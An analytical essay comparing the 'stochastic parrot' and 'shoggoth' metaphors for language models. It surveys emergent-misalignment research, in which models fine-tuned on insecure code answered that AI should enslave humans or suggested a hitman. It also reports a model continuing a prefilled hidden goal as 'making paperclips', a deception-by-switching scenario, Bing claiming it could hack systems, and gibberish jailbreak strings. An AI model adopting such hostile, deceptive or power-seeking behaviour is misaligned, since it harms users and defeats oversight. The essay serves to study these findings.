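In 2025 researchers found what looked like the mask slipping. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered without comment with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a separate copy of GPT-4o judged how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The researchers call this effect emergent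 misalignment.

The control experiments make a hidden monster less likely. When the user asked for the same flawed code, for instance for teaching, the broad hostility did not appear. It seems to matter what the code implies about its writer, who is probably malicious if they slipped the flaws into a stranger's program but is being helpful if they supplied them for a class.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no assistant training to remove. It often gave hostile answers after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. If RLHF were holding back a hostile creature, the base model should have been hostile in both cases. The exact rates are uncertain because the model answered everything in code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a web program, where a hostile message can also count as insecure code.

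A hidden mind with a plan would presumably also be more consistent. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

### Villains from the training text

OpenAI's researchers then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies the feature that most strongly controlled the effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the hostility in the fine-tuned ones. In the pretraining documents, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They later reported in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*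 that training on bad examples also weakens certain other features, and that reactivating some of these makes the model behave well again.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four models with public parameters. Amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in previously well-behaved models. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This is strong evidence that the hostile character that appears when the assistant persona breaks down is another mask, one familiar from human writing.

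Anthropic's work on personas supports the same reading. One team found directions in a model's internal activity for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and the same directions were involved whether a prompt or further training brought out the trait. Another team found an "Assistant Axis", which runs from the assistant at one end to very different characters at the other. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Anthropic reports that models pushed away from the assistant end made up other identities and, when pushed hard enough, sometimes wrote mystical, poetic prose.

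### The assistant as a selected character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combine these findings into the persona selection model, which holds that a network learns to simulate a huge cast of characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how any later training would have rewarded that goal, so the model had apparently borrowed it from fiction.

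They are unsure whether characters explain everything, and they discuss a case that fits neither a hidden mind nor a simple set of masks. In this case, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole still deceives the user. A crude switching mechanism like this could serve a goal that none of the characters has.

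Goals can also arise without personas, since networks that learn chess or Go from scratch by reinforcement learning pursue victory with no human character to imitate. This may become more likely in language models as developers do more reinforcement learning on them. Current tools may also be better at finding features left over from pretraining than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards masks. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of the features it examined were specific to the later stages of training, but a small share of features could still matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues add that their account did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially. For now, masks explain more of the experimental results than a hidden mind does, and the case for a hidden mind rests mainly on what future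 training might produce.

### Human text, unfamiliar machinery

One objection is that if the characters come from human writing, the creature isn't alien at all. @lovetheusers, whose tweet prompted the drawing, called GPT-3 "a mirror". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *On Shoggothim* (2023), describes a language model as a way of condensing the chaos of human writing on the web, closer to a library catalogue than to an individual mind. Alexander suggests that people are also prediction engines, trained by their parents' rewards and punishments to play a pleasing character.

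But learning to predict human text does not force a network to process it as people do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, adds numbers using two pathways, which is not the method taught in schools. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its answer by denying it, then reversed itself and apologised. Other researchers have found that strings of near-gibberish, which no ordinary person would find persuasive, can get models to comply with harmful requests.

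Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the network portraying a human-like character badly, and compare the gibberish strings to getting a story's author drunk. That would explain the errors without a second mind, but it is compatible with the modest reading of the shoggoth. The machinery that produces the character can still be very unlike a person, just as Lovecraft's shoggoths were unlike the makers from whom they took their only language.

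## Whether the two metaphors conflict, and how the press paired them

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked at length with a pre-release version of the chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When he asked about its dark side, it wrote that it could hack into any system on the internet and manipulate any user. It also said it wanted to be "free" and "alive". *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) reports that a friend in the industry congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

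Emily Bender drew a different lesson from the same conversation in *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of her for New York magazine. She said people could respond as if there were an agent in the machine with ill will, which she called the "Terminator fantasy" version, or they could notice that the technology encourages them to see an agent there. In her view, people have built machines that generate text mindlessly but haven't learned "how to stop imagining the mind behind it".

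The conversation fits both readings. Roose had asked Bing for a dark side, and a model can imitate the many found in stories about AI. Bender could have agreed with the friend's remark if it meant only that Bing's usual friendliness was a poor guide to the system underneath.

### What the newspapers printed

The shoggoth was already popular online when newspapers took it up. In March 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used @anthrupad's drawing to explain the stages of training in a series of posts that got nearly 700,000 views. Goujon and Ricci trace the main articles that followed:

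- 12 April, Financial Times: the investor Ian Hogarth, in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. That June he became chair of the British government's AI taskforce.
- 30 May, New York Times: Roose, in *Why an Octopus-like Creature Has Come to Symbolize the State of A.I.*
- 12 June, CNBC: an article in which a leading Lovecraft expert gives his opinion of the meme.
- 21 June, The Economist: the political scientist Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who compare LLMs to markets and bureaucracies.
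- 28 June, Newsweek: the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling.

Accounts of Roose's article in the Times describe a piece about the shoggoth alone. O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, quotes the passages that explain Lovecraft's monsters, the drawing and what its maker meant by it, and none of them mentions a parrot. The octopus in the headline is the shoggoth, not the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. The article may mention parrots in passing elsewhere, but nothing in the quoted passages suggests that it set the two metaphors against each other. The article also did not make the shoggoth famous. Goujon and Ricci's count of posts on X rose steeply from February 2023 and then declined, and the article interrupted that decline only briefly.

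Tetraspace told Roose that comparing a model to a shoggoth didn't necessarily imply that it was evil or sentient. O'Toole, however, interprets the shoggoth as being indifferent to humanity and using the mask to pretend that it cares.

Academics and people who discuss AI online paired the two metaphors. *Against LLM reductionism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, contrasts stochastic parrots with something stranger and more alien. It argues that calling a model "just" a pattern matcher implies further claims that are false or doubtful, such as the claim that it can only memorise. Goujon and Ricci place both images in one series of analogies for LLMs, some mechanical and some organic.

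In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) distinguish deflationary views of LLMs, such as the parrot, from inflationary ones, such as "fully sentient person". They don't list the shoggoth under either. It would fit awkwardly among the inflationary views, because the metaphor's creator didn't claim that LLMs were sentient.

The rivalry may come more from who uses the metaphors than from what the metaphors mean. The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* argues that successful AI metaphors become signals of partisanship, and gives the parrot as an example. Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics going beyond blueprints and parrots* (2026) similarly calls the parrot "shorthand" for criticism of LLMs. The shoggoth likewise became a badge for people who follow debates about AI risk. The two groups disagree about a lot, so their metaphors look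 like opposites.

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal published another piece about the shoggoth that didn't mention the stochastic parrot. *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2025) describes a version of Betley and colleagues' experiment. Berg and Rosenblatt fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws, which took twenty minutes and cost $10. They then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the futures it would like for various groups of people. The original model gave only positive answers, but the fine-tuned model's answers sometimes expressed a wish for the extermination of an entire group, and they were hostile to Jews nearly five times as often as to Black people.

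Berg and Rosenblatt conclude that developers paint a friendly face on an alien intelligence and that the paint comes off easily. Their experiment shows that a little training can change a model's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of a monster inside. By their own account, the altered model sometimes stayed helpful or refused to answer. They also mention OpenAI's finding of a "misaligned persona", which points to a learned role rather than a hidden creature.

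### Comparing them one question at a time

The computer scientist Boaz Barak distrusts both images. In Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, he recommends comparing individual aspects of AI, rather than AI as a whole, to other things.

Barak accepts that the parrot metaphor literally describes the training objective, but he thinks it reveals little about ability. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters had a loss of 1.97, and the version with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 14% and 18% for the correct next token (e^−1.97 and e^−1.73). The larger model was therefore only slightly better at predicting the next token, yet it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

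He jokes that the shoggoth is a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can agree that AI is one. He also thinks Wikipedia's description of shoggoths as solving problems only by size and strength sounds almost like the parrot paper.

The table follows Barak's advice and compares the metaphors one aspect at a time.

| Question | Stochastic parrot | Shoggoth | Do they conflict? |
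|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Predicts likely sequences of words | Predicts text, with a thin layer of further training on top | No |
| Understanding | None | Perhaps some, of an inhuman kind | Yes |
| Goals | None | None of its own, or a hidden goal, depending on the reading | Only if there is a hidden mind |
| Capability | Less than its fluency suggests | Large and hard to predict | Partly |
| Source of danger | The companies that build it and the people who trust it | The system's own behaviour | Yes |

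The two metaphors are closer on mechanism than their imagery suggests. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, writes that behind the mask are "no more than sets of weighted mathematical vectors" that summarise how words go together. This description fits Bender's view, although Farrell's essay accepts the comparison with shoggoths.

Both metaphors also warn people not to trust a model's humanlike appearance. Gupta, Atef and colleagues (2024), in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?*, describe a case from Texas A&M University in May 2023. A teacher pasted students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether the chatbot had written it. ChatGPT wrongly said that it had, the teacher failed the students, and the university denied several of them graduation. The chatbot could not access its past outputs or recognise machine-written text. A teacher who had taken either metaphor seriously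 would not have relied on its answer.

The two camps share a concern about language that makes software sound human. According to a comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, the team at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, says "I asked shoggoth" because "I asked Claude" makes a model sound too much like a person. Bender also objects to such language, and her *Media* page lists *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, a January 2026 article she wrote with Nanna Inie.

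Sterling's version of the shoggoth is even closer to Bender's concerns. In an essay quoted in *Folk stories are never facts* (2023), he calls the meme "a shrewd political comment". He says developers can't untangle the raw network, so the way to make money is to give it a cute mask, meaning the web page and the rest of the public interface. Writing about Bing, Weil similarly asks why a company would want users to believe that a chatbot has intentions.

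People can also hold parts of both views at once. Sam Altman called himself a stochastic parrot on 4 December 2022. Weil reports that early the next year Altman told investors the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us", although he worried more about accidental misuse in the short term.

### The pause letter

The disagreement about the source of danger became public in March 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as research showing that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks.

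That was an odd use of the paper, which denies that language models understand anything. But the paper is about dangers, as its title shows. Bender and her co-authors had written in 2021 that applications designed to imitate people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms".

The four authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and pointed out that they had made similar ones. They objected to the talk of powerful digital minds, which they thought drew attention away from what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to document and disclose their training data and model designs.

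Bender, Gebru and their co-authors agreed with the letter's signatories that large models were dangerous and that governments should act, but the two groups disagreed about whose behaviour to control. A pause above a certain level of capability makes sense if the danger grows with what the system can do, while disclosure and labour rules make sense if the danger lies in how companies build and sell it. A government could adopt both, and the policies are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, because "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had also asked in 2021 whether models were getting too big.

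### Markets and bureaucracies as older shoggoths

Farrell and Shalizi accept that LLMs are shoggoths but deny that this makes them new. Farrell writes that before the industrial revolution, people mostly traded with and worked for people they knew. Personal ties could not organise the knowledge that a complex society needs, so impersonal systems took over: the market, the state bureaucracy and mass democracy. Each condenses human knowledge that no one person could grasp into a form people can use. A market, for example, turns countless facts about supply and demand into prices. An LLM does something similar with written text. On this account, the alien thing behind the mask is human writing seen from an unfamiliar angle.

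A reader of Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence* objected that markets and democracies would vanish if people did, while those who fear AI imagine something that could carry on without us. Another reader replied that Farrell and Shalizi address this fear and reject it. But comparing AI to such institutions doesn't by itself justify rejecting the fear. The comparison shows that people can live with, and partly govern, inhuman systems they have made, but not whether AI will go on depending on people. Barak adds that people use ChatGPT as a tutor or a coding assistant, which has little in common with how a market or a bureaucracy reaches decisions for a whole society.

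In 2025 Farrell and Shalizi developed the idea with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in the journal Science. They argue that large models are mainly a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that treating the models as intelligent agents is a basic mistake.

Shalizi gives a plainer version in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2025). When someone has a chatbot write a job application, the system connects the applicant with the people who wrote thousands of earlier applications, the writers of job-hunting handbooks, and the workers who rated answers for RLHF. He therefore compares it to a library catalogue, which also brought readers into contact with other people's minds.

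The comparison includes the people who wrote the text, whom the shoggoth and the parrot both leave out. But Shalizi goes too far when he says that LLMs do not reason or plan and lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning on a small scale when it chose "rabbit" early as a rhyme. His statement that models aim to reproduce the distribution of their training text fits pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

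People who see LLMs as cultural technologies also disagree with each other. Farrell sets out several versions of the view in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* In Gopnik's version, models lack direct contact with the world, so they are much better at passing on knowledge than at discovering it. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to describe as passing on knowledge, although a program could check them without physical experiments.

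Another version, which Farrell calls interactionism, focuses on how people receive what models write. People are so quick to detect agents that they find them in clouds and wind, and until recently nearly all language came from someone. This supports Bender's interpretation of the Bing conversation. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby takes a structuralist view that undercuts her argument about meaning. He holds that the most important properties of language don't depend on the world it describes or on what speakers intend, so a model can produce real culture without intention.

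### Effects on regulation and public opinion

Kempt and Lavie worry that the parrot image may reduce demand for regulation. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how someone might reason that if LLMs are simple statistical processors, the main problem is that people take them too seriously, and most of the risk should disappear once people stop. They quote an essay by Noam Chomsky and colleagues, which concludes that "we can only laugh or cry at their popularity".

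The people who coined the phrase do not reason this way. The parrot paper asked for compulsory disclosure, and Bender's *Media* page has a heading for her presentations to policymakers. In Weil's profile, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, alarmed by what he called "counterfeit people", wants strict liability for the companies that make them. Christopher Manning, a Stanford linguist who rejects Bender's theory of meaning, also favours laws, though he doubts that sensible ones will come soon and opposes slowing development. Someone's view on whether language models understand language is therefore a poor guide to their view on regulation. Kempt and Lavie could still be right about people who know the phrase but not the paper, though they support this with an argument and not with measurements.

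Writers have used the shoggoth to support quite different policies. In his article, Hogarth called for a slowdown. Berg and Rosenblatt, who presented their results to senators and White House staff, want the United States to find better ways of giving AI human values before its rivals do.

Some evidence links metaphors in general to attitudes. *From tools to thieves* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, collected more than 12,000 responses over a year from Americans who gave their own metaphors for AI. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI sound, predicted about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it. But this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because people who already trust AI may choose friendlier ones.

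Gupta and colleagues report a 2020 experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. In it, Khadpe and colleagues used different metaphors to present a conversational agent to people, then asked whether they would want to use it. The more competent the metaphor made the agent sound, the less people wanted to adopt it or cooperate with it. Warmer metaphors made them cooperate more and talk to it for longer, but had no significant effect on whether they wanted to adopt it.

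If that result carries over to chatbots, calling one a parrot could make people more willing to use it, because they would expect less of it. This would fit Kempt and Lavie's concern that people who underrate the technology become more vulnerable to its risks. We still wouldn't know whether those people want less regulation, because neither study presented people with either metaphor and then asked what governments should do.
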